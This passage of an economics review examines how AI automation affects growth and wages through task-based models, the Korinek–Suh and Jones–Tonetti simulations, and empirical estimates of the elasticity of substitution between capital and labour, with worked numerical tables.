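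Researchers may also find ways to need less compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists better extrapolation from small experiments, experiments that use less compute, and improvements that need no experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, the same compute would allow a thousand times as many tests. A one-off gain would raise the ceiling only once, but continuing gains could keep raising it.

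Even without a compute bottleneck, software progress sustains itself only if the returns to software research are high enough, meaning that the software counterpart of λ/β exceeds 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects estimates of this ratio, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. All are probably too high, because compute grew quickly in the same years and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on it.

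Tadepalli's own estimate, 1.07, concerns how efficiently AI systems use compute when they do research. His model adds a second condition, that AI takes over the remaining human research work quickly enough. He assumes a σ of 0.61 between research tasks, borrowed from a model of the wider economy, and leaves out compute for experiments. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. The pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty and σ for only 2 percent, though he never lets σ rise above 0.83.

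To avoid choosing a value for σ, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model raises research productivity today. On their rough calculation, self-sustaining acceleration requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI performance, to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. Reports from AI engineers suggest an increase of about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents, and this figure has been rising.

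## Automation as a change in who performs which task, 1998 to the present

A supermarket that installs self-service tills needs fewer cashiers, but it still needs people to stock the shelves and deal with complaints. A single elasticity of substitution, σ, for the whole economy describes this partial replacement badly. If σ is below 1, better machines can only raise labour's share of income, while a σ above 1 implies that machines can readily replace people even in work that no machine can yet do.

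Task models divide production into tasks, such as welding a car door or reading a medical scan. Once a task has been automated, a machine can do it instead of a worker, so machines and workers are perfect substitutes in that task. But the tasks may be poor substitutes for each other, because good welding does not make up for bad design. In these models, automation moves tasks from workers to machines, and σ measures only how easily one task can substitute for another.

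### Zeira's model and the invention of new tasks

Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. In the version that Aghion and colleagues present, output is a Cobb–Douglas combination of many tasks. One unit of labour does one unit of a task that nobody has automated, and one unit of capital does one unit of a task that somebody has. Adding up the exponents of the automated tasks gives capital's exponent a, and the economy as a whole has the familiar function

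Y = M × K^a × L^(1−a).

Here *a* measures how much of the work machines do. As *a* rises, capital's share of income rises. Long-run growth rises too, because output per worker grows at the growth rate of *M* divided by 1 − *a*. If *M* grows by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.67 percent when *a* is 0.4 and by 2.5 percent when *a* is 0.6.

Machines took over many tasks in the twentieth century, so Zeira's model implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen, but according to Kaldor's facts, neither did. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested a reason in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, researchers can either automate an existing task or invent a new one that at first only people can do. If the two kinds of research keep pace with each other, the automated fraction of tasks, the growth rate and the income shares all stay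 constant. Automation also makes labour cheaper, which encourages firms to invent new tasks for people.

New tasks may not really be new. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into much smaller pieces than job descriptions do. Writing prompts for an AI model is a new job, but it consists of things people already did, such as defining a goal, drafting a text, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If new jobs only recombine old pieces, a machine that can do all the pieces can do a new job as soon as that job appears. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also keep the list of tasks fixed. They count the satellite-guided tractor as a new procedure for the old task of tilling the soil, which farmers first did by hand and then with an ox and plough. They add that where tasks are complements, a longer list of necessary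 tasks could easily reduce output.

### Automation when tasks are complements

Aghion and colleagues explain Kaldor's facts without new tasks, by making the existing tasks gross complements. Suppose there is a fixed range of tasks, equally important, and x is the amount done of each. Output is

Y = [average of x^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero.

Let b be the share of tasks that machines perform. Firms spread capital evenly over these tasks, so each gets K/b. Each of the others gets L/(1 − b) units of labour. Then

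Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

In the first term, b × b^(−ρ) is b^(1−ρ), and the second term simplifies in the same way. The result is a CES function of AK and BL,

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where A = b^((1−ρ)/ρ) and B = (1 − b)^((1−ρ)/ρ).

Because ρ is negative, the exponent (1 − ρ)/ρ is also negative, so A falls and B rises when b rises. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is −2, so if b goes from 0.5 to 0.75, A falls from 4 to 1.78 and B rises from 4 to 16. Automation has the same effect on total output as having more workers and fewer machines, although one would expect it to augment capital. The same machines are spread over more tasks, which leaves fewer machines for each task, while the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks.

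Automating another task raises output only if capital is plentiful enough that each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour (K/b > L/(1 − b)). Otherwise firms have no reason to automate it.

### Why the wage rises and then falls

Take an economy with σ = 0.5, ten units of capital and one unit of labour. Output is then 1/(b²/10 + (1 − b)²).

| Automated share of tasks, b | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Output | Labour's share | Wage | Rent on one unit of capital |
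|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 1.3 | 1.76 | 99% | 1.74 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 3.64 | 91% | 3.31 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 14.3 | 3.3 | 7.19 | 65% | 4.66 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 13.3 | 4 | 8.42 | 53% | 4.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 10 | 10.99 | 11% | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| 10/11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automating half of the remaining tasks, from b = 0.5 to b = 0.75, cuts labour's share from 91 to 53 percent, yet the wage rises by a third. Soon afterwards the wage collapses. The formula for the marginal product of labour shows why:

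wage = [(1 − b) × Y/L]^(1/σ).

The wage depends on output multiplied by the share of tasks left to workers. As b rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the workers' share halves but output rises 2.3-fold, so the product rises. As b rises from 0.75 to 0.9, their share falls by 60 percent while output rises by only 30 percent, and the wage falls by 73 percent.

Each additional automated task adds less to output because capital per automated task falls relative to labour per remaining task. At b = 0.5, an automated task gets ten times as much capital as a remaining task gets labour, so automating one more task raises output a lot. At b = 10/11, every task gets 11 units of either capital or labour, and automating another would not raise output. The wage peaks at b = 0.70.

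If b rises past 10/11, firms employ some workers alongside machines in automated tasks, where one more worker adds as much output as one more machine. Each earns 1, and output is K + L. The wage then returns to what it would be if machines could do none of the tasks.

With more capital, the wage starts to fall at a higher value of b. When b = 0.9, the wage is 1.21 if K is 10 but 30.5 if K is 100, because workers are again scarce relative to machines. Benjamin Jones (2026) likewise argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that bottlenecks can make automation benefit workers. But adding capital no longer raises the wage once b reaches 1.

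### Steady growth from steady automation

The same model can produce balanced growth. The exponent (1 − ρ)/ρ equals −1/(1 − σ), so if the share of tasks left to workers shrinks by x percent a year, B grows by

x/(1 − σ) percent a year.

With σ = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year makes B grow by 2 percent a year. As b approaches 1, A converges to 1. In the long run, therefore, all progress augments labour, as Uzawa's theorem requires, even though every invention in this economy is a machine that replaces people.

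Automation raises capital's share of income by giving machines more tasks. Capital accumulation lowers that share through Baumol's cost disease, because the output of the automated tasks becomes cheaper. In an example by Aghion and colleagues that starts with no automation, capital's share rises from zero and levels off at about a third. Workers continue to earn about two thirds of all income, even as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero.

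This model explains Kaldor's facts without assuming that new tasks arrive at just the right pace, but it does assume that a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, and nothing in the model explains why that fraction should stay constant. Saving also has to be high enough for capital to keep up with automation.

### Korinek and Suh: a race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh turn this last condition into a full model of the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the computation a machine needs to perform them. Tasks below a threshold of complexity can be automated, and the threshold rises exponentially, like the performance of computer chips. The path of b then depends on how human work is distributed across levels of complexity.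 If the complexity of human work has no maximum, b approaches 1 without reaching it. If it has a maximum, perhaps because brains have finite computing capacity, b reaches 1 on a definite date.

Labour is scarce and earns more than capital while b is below K/(K + L), which is 10/11 in the worked example. Once b passes that threshold, a worker and a machine earn the same. The threshold doesn't depend on σ, but σ affects how abruptly the wage falls before b reaches it. Korinek and Suh also work out the case K = 10 with σ = 0.2, where the wage rises until b is about 0.83 and then falls by about 85 percent before b reaches 10/11.

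People in the model save according to the Euler equation, so capital accumulates in response to automation. If M is the output of one unit of capital when machines do everything, consumption and capital eventually grow at the rate

G = (M − θ − δ)/η.

Korinek and Suh set M at 0.5, θ at 4 percent, δ at 10 percent and η at 2, which makes G 18 percent a year. Wages in the long run depend on how G compares with x, the percentage of remaining tasks automated each year:

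- If x is at most (1 − σ)G, which is 9 percent with σ = 0.5, wages grow at the rate x/(1 − σ). Faster automation makes them grow faster.
- If x is between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow at the rate (G − x)/σ. Automation of 12 percent a year gives wage growth of 12 percent, but at 18 percent wages stop growing.
- If x is above 18 percent, the wage falls to M and stays there.

In the middle range wages grow more slowly than output, so labour's share goes to zero while workers keep getting richer. (The paper's proposition has the share going to one, apparently a slip.)

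These thresholds are high because capital accumulates so fast. Growth of 18 percent a year requires people to save 56 percent of output. If they saved 24.5 percent, as in the American example, capital in this economy would eventually grow by only 2.25 percent a year, and wages would collapse if more than 2.25 percent of the remaining tasks were automated each year.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. All of them start with 61 percent of tasks automated and a labour share of 66 percent.

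| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of remaining tasks each year, never complete | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, then a long tail | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

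The starting values put the economy just past the peak of its wage curve (b = 0.58 for that amount of capital), so wages rise at first only because capital keeps growing. The wage starts at 1.40 and falls to 0.50, a loss of almost two thirds. Nobody in the model becomes poor, because a single representative household owns all the capital and does all the work. For people who own no capital, the wage would be their whole income.

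The fourth scenario shows that a collapse in wages need not be permanent. Automation at first outpaces capital accumulation, but capital then catches up, and labour becomes scarce again in the remaining tasks.

Several extensions change the path of wages. If a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for 10 percent of income, capital can't accumulate without limit. Wages then peak after about 10 years and fall to the return on capital after 25 years, even under business as usual. If machines also take over enough of the research that raises M, wages can take off along with output, because a worker's wage never falls below M. If workers differ in the most complex task they can do, a shrinking group at the top earns ever more while everyone else earns what a machine earns.

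Society could also reserve some work for people, such as the work of judges and priests. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest long-run wage growth would start limiting automation around year 14, to 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Wages would then keep growing exponentially. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced.

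### Weak links

How much output gains from automating part of the economy depends heavily on σ. Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that now earn a share s of income. The term for these tasks disappears from the CES formula, and what remains is 1 − s of the old total, so output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by 2 percent, and if σ is 0.3, by less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". In a talk in May 2026, Jones gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because of a faulty seal.

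They also apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in this work would raise output by just under a fifth. I think this underestimates the likely gain, because the formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, whereas cognitive workers would presumably look for other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double and output would rise by 48 percent. With σ = 0.5, the same move would increase the gain from 50 to 100 percent. Perfect retraining is also unrealistic, so the actual gain probably lies between the estimates with and without it.

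Weak links can protect individual occupations. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their work. He expects that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks will sometimes raise pay, but that automating all of them will lower it, as with Uber drivers. This is the same logic as in the worked example, applied to a single occupation.

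### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti quantify the model using American data for private business from 1950 to 2023, for farming from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. In their version, the productivity of machines and workers can differ from task to task, and a firm switches a task to machines when that becomes cheaper. If machines improve smoothly, the two methods cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. TFP rises afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people do.

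They first measure A and B for the economy as a whole. (Their paper swaps the two letters.) In private business, B grew by 2.3 percent a year and TFP by 1.2 percent. TFP growth is the average of A's growth and B's growth, weighted by capital's share (35 percent) and labour's share (65 percent), so A must have fallen by about 1 percent a year.

The formula A = b^((1−ρ)/ρ) implies that A falls when machines spread to more tasks, which is surprising for the decades that brought the computer. This fall suggests an answer to the puzzle Uzawa's theorem raised about ever-better equipment. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that better machines, which lower capital's share, and automation, which raises it, can offset each other and leave growth balanced.

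The next step requires the automated share of tasks, b, which no statistical office records. Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches sources and writes reports, to estimate it. The system listed 100 or more essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated what percentage of each task was automated at roughly ten-year intervals. For private business, the average was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks not yet automated each year. The instructions for the car industry allowed only tasks that existed both in 1950 and today, so the method leaves out new work of the kind that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

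Finally, Jones and Tonetti need to know how much labour the newly automated tasks had been using, and they assume it was at least as much as the average remaining task used. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at arithmetic, so arithmetic took a lot of labour even though it was easy to automate.

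With σ = 0.3, automation of 1.7 percent a year accounts for at least 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points, of the annual growth of B, which is slightly more than B actually grew. Workers' own improvement at given tasks, together with any progress that helped all tasks equally, therefore made a zero or negative contribution. The TFP figures already exclude the effect of better education, which makes this result less odd. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer. If so, nearly all TFP growth must have come from machines, which improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

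If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had improved just as quickly at the tasks they already did, 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent, because machines would have kept improving at tasks that mattered less and less.

| Sector | Automation stops in | Minimum share of TFP growth lost |
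|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 20% |

The 87 percent figure is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. With σ = 0.1 it is 57 percent, and with σ = 0.5 it is 134 percent, which means TFP would have declined. If automation was half as fast as Deep Research estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result largely disappears. In a draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT to date automation the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

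### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then let research drive the process. Research uses up part of output, its discoveries make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the higher output pays for more research. Ideas get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and his co-authors estimated. Roughly, the strength of the whole feedback loop is

(growth of workers' own productivity + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output,

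with all growth rates taken at the start of the simulation. Growth can explode if this number is above 1. A lower σ makes it smaller.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. The feedback is about 0.95, just below the level at which growth explodes. Growth in income per person starts at 2 percent a year and reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth, or 15 percent in the newer figures from Jones's talk. Growth would eventually approach 19 percent a year, but so slowly that this rate has little practical meaning.

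In the second, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The feedback is then about 2. In the May figures, growth is 4.7 percent at the start, 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, when income per person is 3.2 times as high as on the old trend. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation begins in 2020, so growth should now be above 5 percent. American productivity growth has stayed close to its long-run average, so if the economy is on such a path, it started later than the simulation assumes.

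In each simulation, Jones and Tonetti also vary how far automation eventually goes. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve, and nearly all income goes to labour. If machines can do every task by some date, growth explodes and nearly all income goes to capital. In the first simulation, the two cases look alike for about 75 years, so growth data would give almost no warning of which one was coming.

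### Could general-purpose AI remove the weak links faster?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) takes the other side and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It accepts the weak-links model but rejects using past automation to predict the future, because earlier machines each did one job and somebody had to invent another machine for the next, whereas AI systems can carry over what they learn from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would hardly show this difference.

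The two sides disagree mostly about dates. Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that seem likely to need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, once robots can do general physical work. Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering when the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. The worked example supports this, because output is K + L for any σ once b passes 10/11. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if tasks are automated fast enough.

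The historical record is a good guide to how quickly firms replaced people with specialised machines, but a much weaker guide to a technology that can learn the next task by itself, so I would not treat the first simulation as a forecast. An early date for general-purpose robots is also a guess, and the model cannot confirm it. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which has taken more than twenty years to develop since a desert race in 2005. He also stresses that growth speeds up only when the vast majority of weak links are gone, so a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay it for a long time.

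Bayesian Investor expects weak links after 2030, but mainly in inputs such as energy. A shortage of energy may limit output much as a shortage of workers would, but its effect on wages is quite different because the owners of whatever is scarce collect the income, as in Korinek and Suh's version with minerals.

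## Measuring the elasticity between capital and labour

Most of Jones and Tonetti's results assume a σ of 0.3, which they chose after reading decades of studies on capital and labour. The estimates in those studies range from about 0.3 to well above 1, so they don't settle whether capital and labour are gross complements or gross substitutes.

### Why one history fits many elasticities

Suppose that over thirty years output per worker and capital per worker both rise by 50 percent, while capital's share of income rises from 35 to 40 percent. If everything is measured relative to the first year, the CES formulas for income shares can be solved for the technology that fits these facts:

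A = (40/35)^(1/ρ) × Y/K,

B = (60/65)^(1/ρ) × Y/L.

Any σ other than 1 gives an answer. The table shows two examples and what each predicts if the capital stock then doubles while technology and the workforce stay the same.

| σ | Change in A over thirty years | Change in B over thirty years | Capital's share after the capital stock doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −12.5% | +62.5% | 25% |
| 2 | +31% | +28% | 49% |

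Both rows match output, wages and the return on capital exactly, yet they disagree about whether more capital would help or hurt labour's share. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that the problem is general. A record of output, inputs and marginal products over time cannot identify σ, however long it is. The share formulas show why:

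growth of capital's income relative to labour's = ρ × (growth of K/L + growth of A/B).

Each year of data adds one equation, but it also adds one unknown, that year's change in A/B.

The same difficulty arises in estimating the demand for coffee from its price and sales. If people's taste for coffee also changes, the data mix the effect of taste with the effect of price. A bad harvest helps separate them because it raises the price without changing tastes. Similarly, to measure σ, economists need a change in wages or the cost of capital that is unrelated to technology, or they must make an assumption about how technology changed.

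### Assuming a path for technology

In the example, capital's income relative to labour's rose by 24 percent while capital per worker rose by 50 percent. These figures give a σ of 2.1 if we assume that A and B grew equally fast, but about 0.5 if we assume that B outpaced A by 2.1 percent a year.

Actual estimates of σ also depend on what is assumed about technology. Oberfield and Raval (2021) report in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* that in 1976 Ernst Berndt estimated σ at about 1 for the United States by assuming that technology favoured neither capital nor labour. Later studies that dropped this assumption found values from 0.5 to 0.9.

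León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) show that a wrong assumption about technical progress can bias the estimate substantially. The same three economists were more hopeful in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, where they generated artificial data with a known σ and checked which methods could recover it. The best method estimated the production function together with the equations for wages and the return on capital, all normalised to a baseline. This is consistent with the 1978 proof because the assumed path of technology supplies the missing information, but in real data nobody can observe that path without already knowing σ.

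Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity*, uses statistical model selection to estimate how A and B moved in American industries. Young finds that the productivities of capital and labour trade off against each other in the long run. Jones and Tonetti report that Young's σ is around 0.4 to 0.5 and that A has been falling. A task model would produce this pattern, since automation lowers A and raises B. The estimate still assumes a stable long-run relationship between A and B, though this is weaker than assuming a fixed trend.

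### Comparing countries

The best-known estimate above 1 comes from *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013), which used data on corporations in 59 countries between 1975 and 2012 to study why labour's share has fallen. Labour's share of corporate value added fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide, and it trended downwards in 42 of the countries. Over the same period, investment goods such as computers and machinery became about 25 percent cheaper relative to consumption goods.

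Cheaper investment goods lower the rent on capital. With a CES function, each 1 percent fall in the rent raises capital's share by about σ − 1 percent. If σ is below 1, that number is negative, so cheaper investment goods would have raised labour's share.

Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ by comparing trends across countries. Labour's share tended to fall further where investment goods became cheaper faster, and the strength of this relationship implied a σ of about 1.25. At that value, a 25 percent fall in the rent on capital would raise capital's share of income from 40 percent to about 43 percent, which accounts for roughly half of the worldwide fall in labour's share.

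Technological trends can distort this comparison only if they differ between countries. For example, if capital-augmenting technology advanced faster where equipment prices fell faster, the estimate of σ would be too high. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate the error at less than 0.05 if that technology followed the same pattern across countries as TFP.

A more serious objection is that the relationship loses its statistical significance when they replace the corporate labour share with that of the whole economy. They prefer the corporate share because, outside corporations, statisticians must guess how much of a shopkeeper's income is a wage and how much is a return on the shop. But corporations produce only about 60 percent of value added, so a result that is significant only in corporate data is a weak basis for a national σ.

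The regression also assumes that σ is the same in every country. But in an earlier version of their paper, from 2014, Oberfield and Raval found that σ was substantially higher in less-developed countries.

### Building up from factories

Oberfield and Raval compare American factories in the same year, in places with different wages. They estimate σ from how much more capital per worker factories use where wages are higher. Wages might be high in a place because its factories have unusual technology, so Oberfield and Raval look for wage differences that have other causes. A pleasant climate, for example, can attract workers to an area without changing what its machines can do. Their estimates of σ for a single factory are roughly between 0.3 and 0.5.

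The σ of the whole industry is higher. When wages rise, factories that rely mostly on machines gain a cost advantage and take customers from those that rely mostly on workers. The industry then uses more capital per worker even if no factory changes its methods. In the simplest version,

industry σ = (1 − χ) × factory σ + χ × ε,

where ε is the percentage of sales a factory loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. χ (chi) measures how much factories differ. It is the variance of their capital shares, weighted by size, divided by α(1 − α), where α is capital's share in the industry.

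Suppose capital accounts for 30 percent of costs in half of an industry and 50 percent in the other half. Then α is 0.4 and χ is 0.01/0.24, or 0.042. With a factory σ of 0.4 and an ε of 4, the industry σ is 0.38 + 0.17 = 0.55, and almost a third of it comes from customers switching between factories. If all factories had the same capital share, χ would be zero. If half used only machines and the rest only workers, χ would be 1 and the industry σ would equal ε, even though no factory could substitute between capital and labour.

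Oberfield and Raval estimate that σ for American manufacturing as a whole is between 0.5 and 0.7 and has declined slightly since the early 1970s. Their method has a great advantage over studies of national trends because it needs no assumption about how technology changed over time. But manufacturing is a small part of a modern economy, and the estimate describes choices among existing methods. When they allow firms to develop new methods in response to prices, σ moves closer to 1 but does not exceed it.

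### Averaging over the literature

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for three problems.

One problem is publication bias, which accounts for at least half of the fall, according to an earlier version of the paper by Gechert and colleagues. Researchers who get a negative σ may discard it and try again because it makes no economic sense, whereas an estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible. If the true value were 0.3 and estimates scattered around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, discarding the negative ones would raise the average to 0.53. The other two problems are comparing countries and leaving out the equation that links the return on capital to its marginal product. Studies that don't normalise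 the production function also tend to overestimate σ.

The figure of 0.3 is therefore what an ideal study would be expected to find, given Gechert and colleagues' view of what makes a study ideal. Anyone who trusts comparisons between countries more than they do would get a higher number. Still, Oberfield and Raval's factory data and Young's industry data, analysed with quite different methods, also suggest a σ below 1. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable for capital and labour in the United States, and the case for a value above 1 is weak.

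### Why labour's share has fallen

If σ is below 1, neither cheaper machines nor a larger stock of capital can explain the fall in labour's share. Thomas Piketty proposed a larger stock of capital as the cause, using a σ of 1.3 to 1.6.

Oberfield and Raval attribute the fall in labour's share of income in American manufacturing to technology. The share fell by more than 15 percentage points over several decades, compared with 8 points for the whole economy. They calculate that technical change favouring capital took 20 points off labour's share in manufacturing between 1970 and 2010, and did so faster after 2000. Labour became more expensive relative to capital, which offset part of the loss. But this "bias" towards capital is a residual, much like TFP, so it would include the effects of both automation and moving labour-intensive work abroad.

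Offshoring probably doesn't explain all of the decline in labour's share, because the share also fell in China, India and Mexico, where much of the offshored work went. According to NBER's *Trends in Factor Shares*, most of the decline took place within industries rather than through a shift towards industries that use little labour.

Market power can reduce labour's share of income without any change in technology. Labour's share of income equals its share of costs divided by the ratio of price to cost. If labour accounts for 65 percent of costs and firms charge 10 percent above cost, workers get 59 percent of income. If the markup rises to 20 percent, they get 54 percent. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that markups had generally risen and explained part of the decline in labour's share.

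The cause of a fall in labour's share makes a large difference to how people fare. In their model, the same fall brings the average household a large gain when cheaper investment goods cause it and a small loss when higher markups do. The cause also affects the remedy. With a σ of 0.5, as in the first row of the table above, doubling the capital stock would raise labour's share from 60 to 75 percent, even though that share had been falling.

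None of these studies covers the years when AI came into wide use. The worldwide data end in 2012 and the manufacturing calculation ends in 2010, so they can't explain the American share's record low in 2026.

### The income of computers

Computers show more directly what happens when one kind of capital becomes extremely cheap. Jones and Tonetti tracked the share of American private business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, while computing power has grown enormously.

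A σ below 1 between computing and other inputs would produce a fall like the one since 2000. Firms also found new uses for computers in these years, which should have pushed the share up, so the decline strengthens the case that σ is low.

Hardware's share of income can fall even if computers are good substitutes for workers. A computer needs software, and if the two are complements, cheaper hardware shifts income towards software owners. Suppose hardware and software together went from 10 to 12 percent of income, while hardware's part of that total dropped from 40 to 25 percent. Hardware's share of all income would fall from 4 to 3 percent, even though the two together had taken income from labour.

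Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, finds something close to this pattern after separating information and communication technology (ICT) and intellectual property (IP), such as software, from traditional capital. Together, ICT and IP are gross substitutes for labour, while traditional capital is a gross complement, a difference that a single σ for all capital would hide. Jerbashian also estimates a σ below 1 between ICT and IP, using data from nine European countries from 1996 to 2020.

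### From older machines to AI

Past estimates of σ average over capital such as lathes, lorries and office buildings. AI may replace workers more easily than these do, so a σ of 0.5 for capital in general is weak evidence of the σ between AI and labour.

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, is one of the first attempts to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI capital. It extends the nested production function of Krusell and colleagues by combining AI capital with the bundle of skilled labour and equipment. The estimated σ between AI capital and the bundle is 0.89, so the two are mild complements.

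AI chips have existed for too short a time to support such an estimate, so Luduvice and Pinheiro used investment in computers and related equipment instead, and applied the conditions specific to AI only from 2013. To help identify σ, they also built a quality-adjusted price index for AI chips, which fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024. Even so, the result is more informative about servers than about AI systems that can do a day's work unaided. The model also assumes that AI combines only with the skilled bundle, so it can't be used to test whether AI replaces less skilled workers directly.

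The estimate is statistically below 1, but how far below matters a great deal for AI. AI capital earns about 2.4 percent of the skilled bundle's income. With a σ of 0.5, unlimited AI capital would raise the bundle's output by only 2.5 percent. With a σ of 0.89, the gain would be a little over 20 percent, and with a σ of 1 or more, it would have no limit. These elasticities would be hard to tell apart for small changes in AI.

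One of Luduvice and Pinheiro's experiments shows how much the other parameters matter too. Halving the price of AI capital raises output by about 1 percent in the long run. Doubling AI's weight in the production function, which they interpret as broader use of AI, lowers output by 1.9 percent, because production then depends more on an input that is still scarce. Firms would not choose a method that left them worse off, so the second result is better read as a warning about mandated adoption than as a forecast.

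Other models assume a value for σ. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, found no direct estimates for AI and labour in Latin America, so they tried both 0.8 and 1.5. At 0.8, cheaper AI increases employment in jobs with legal protections. At 1.5, it reduces that employment and the informal sector absorbs more workers. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), AI raises wages unless its σ with labour exceeds a threshold that Yango calls empirically implausible. Nearly all the evidence concerns earlier machines, so it is too soon to rule out values above that threshold for AI.

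In task models, σ measures substitution between tasks, and estimates for capital and labour can overstate it. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the rent on machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more capital per worker. The measured σ between capital and labour is 0.5. But if 3 points of that response came from relying more on tasks that machines already did, and 2 points from giving machines tasks that workers used to do, the σ between tasks is only 0.3. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates for capital and labour as an upper limit on the σ between tasks, which could be much closer to zero.

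### When σ changes with the mix of inputs

Even a perfect estimate of σ for AI today might not hold after a very large increase in AI, because σ may not stay constant. A dispute about remote work illustrates this problem.

In 2025 Matthew Barnett, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, asked what would happen if AI could do every task that people can do remotely. He used an AI model to sort tasks and put the remote ones at 34 percent of the total. To find out how well remote and on-site work replace each other, he used American data from 2008 onwards, in which most of the variation came from the sudden move to home working during the COVID-19 pandemic. His optimistic σ was 10. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, the CES function would give

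Y = (0.34 × 1000^0.9 + 0.66)^(1/0.9),

or about 300 times today's output. With his pessimistic σ of 0.5, output would rise only about 1.5-fold, or up to threefold if displaced workers moved into on-site jobs.

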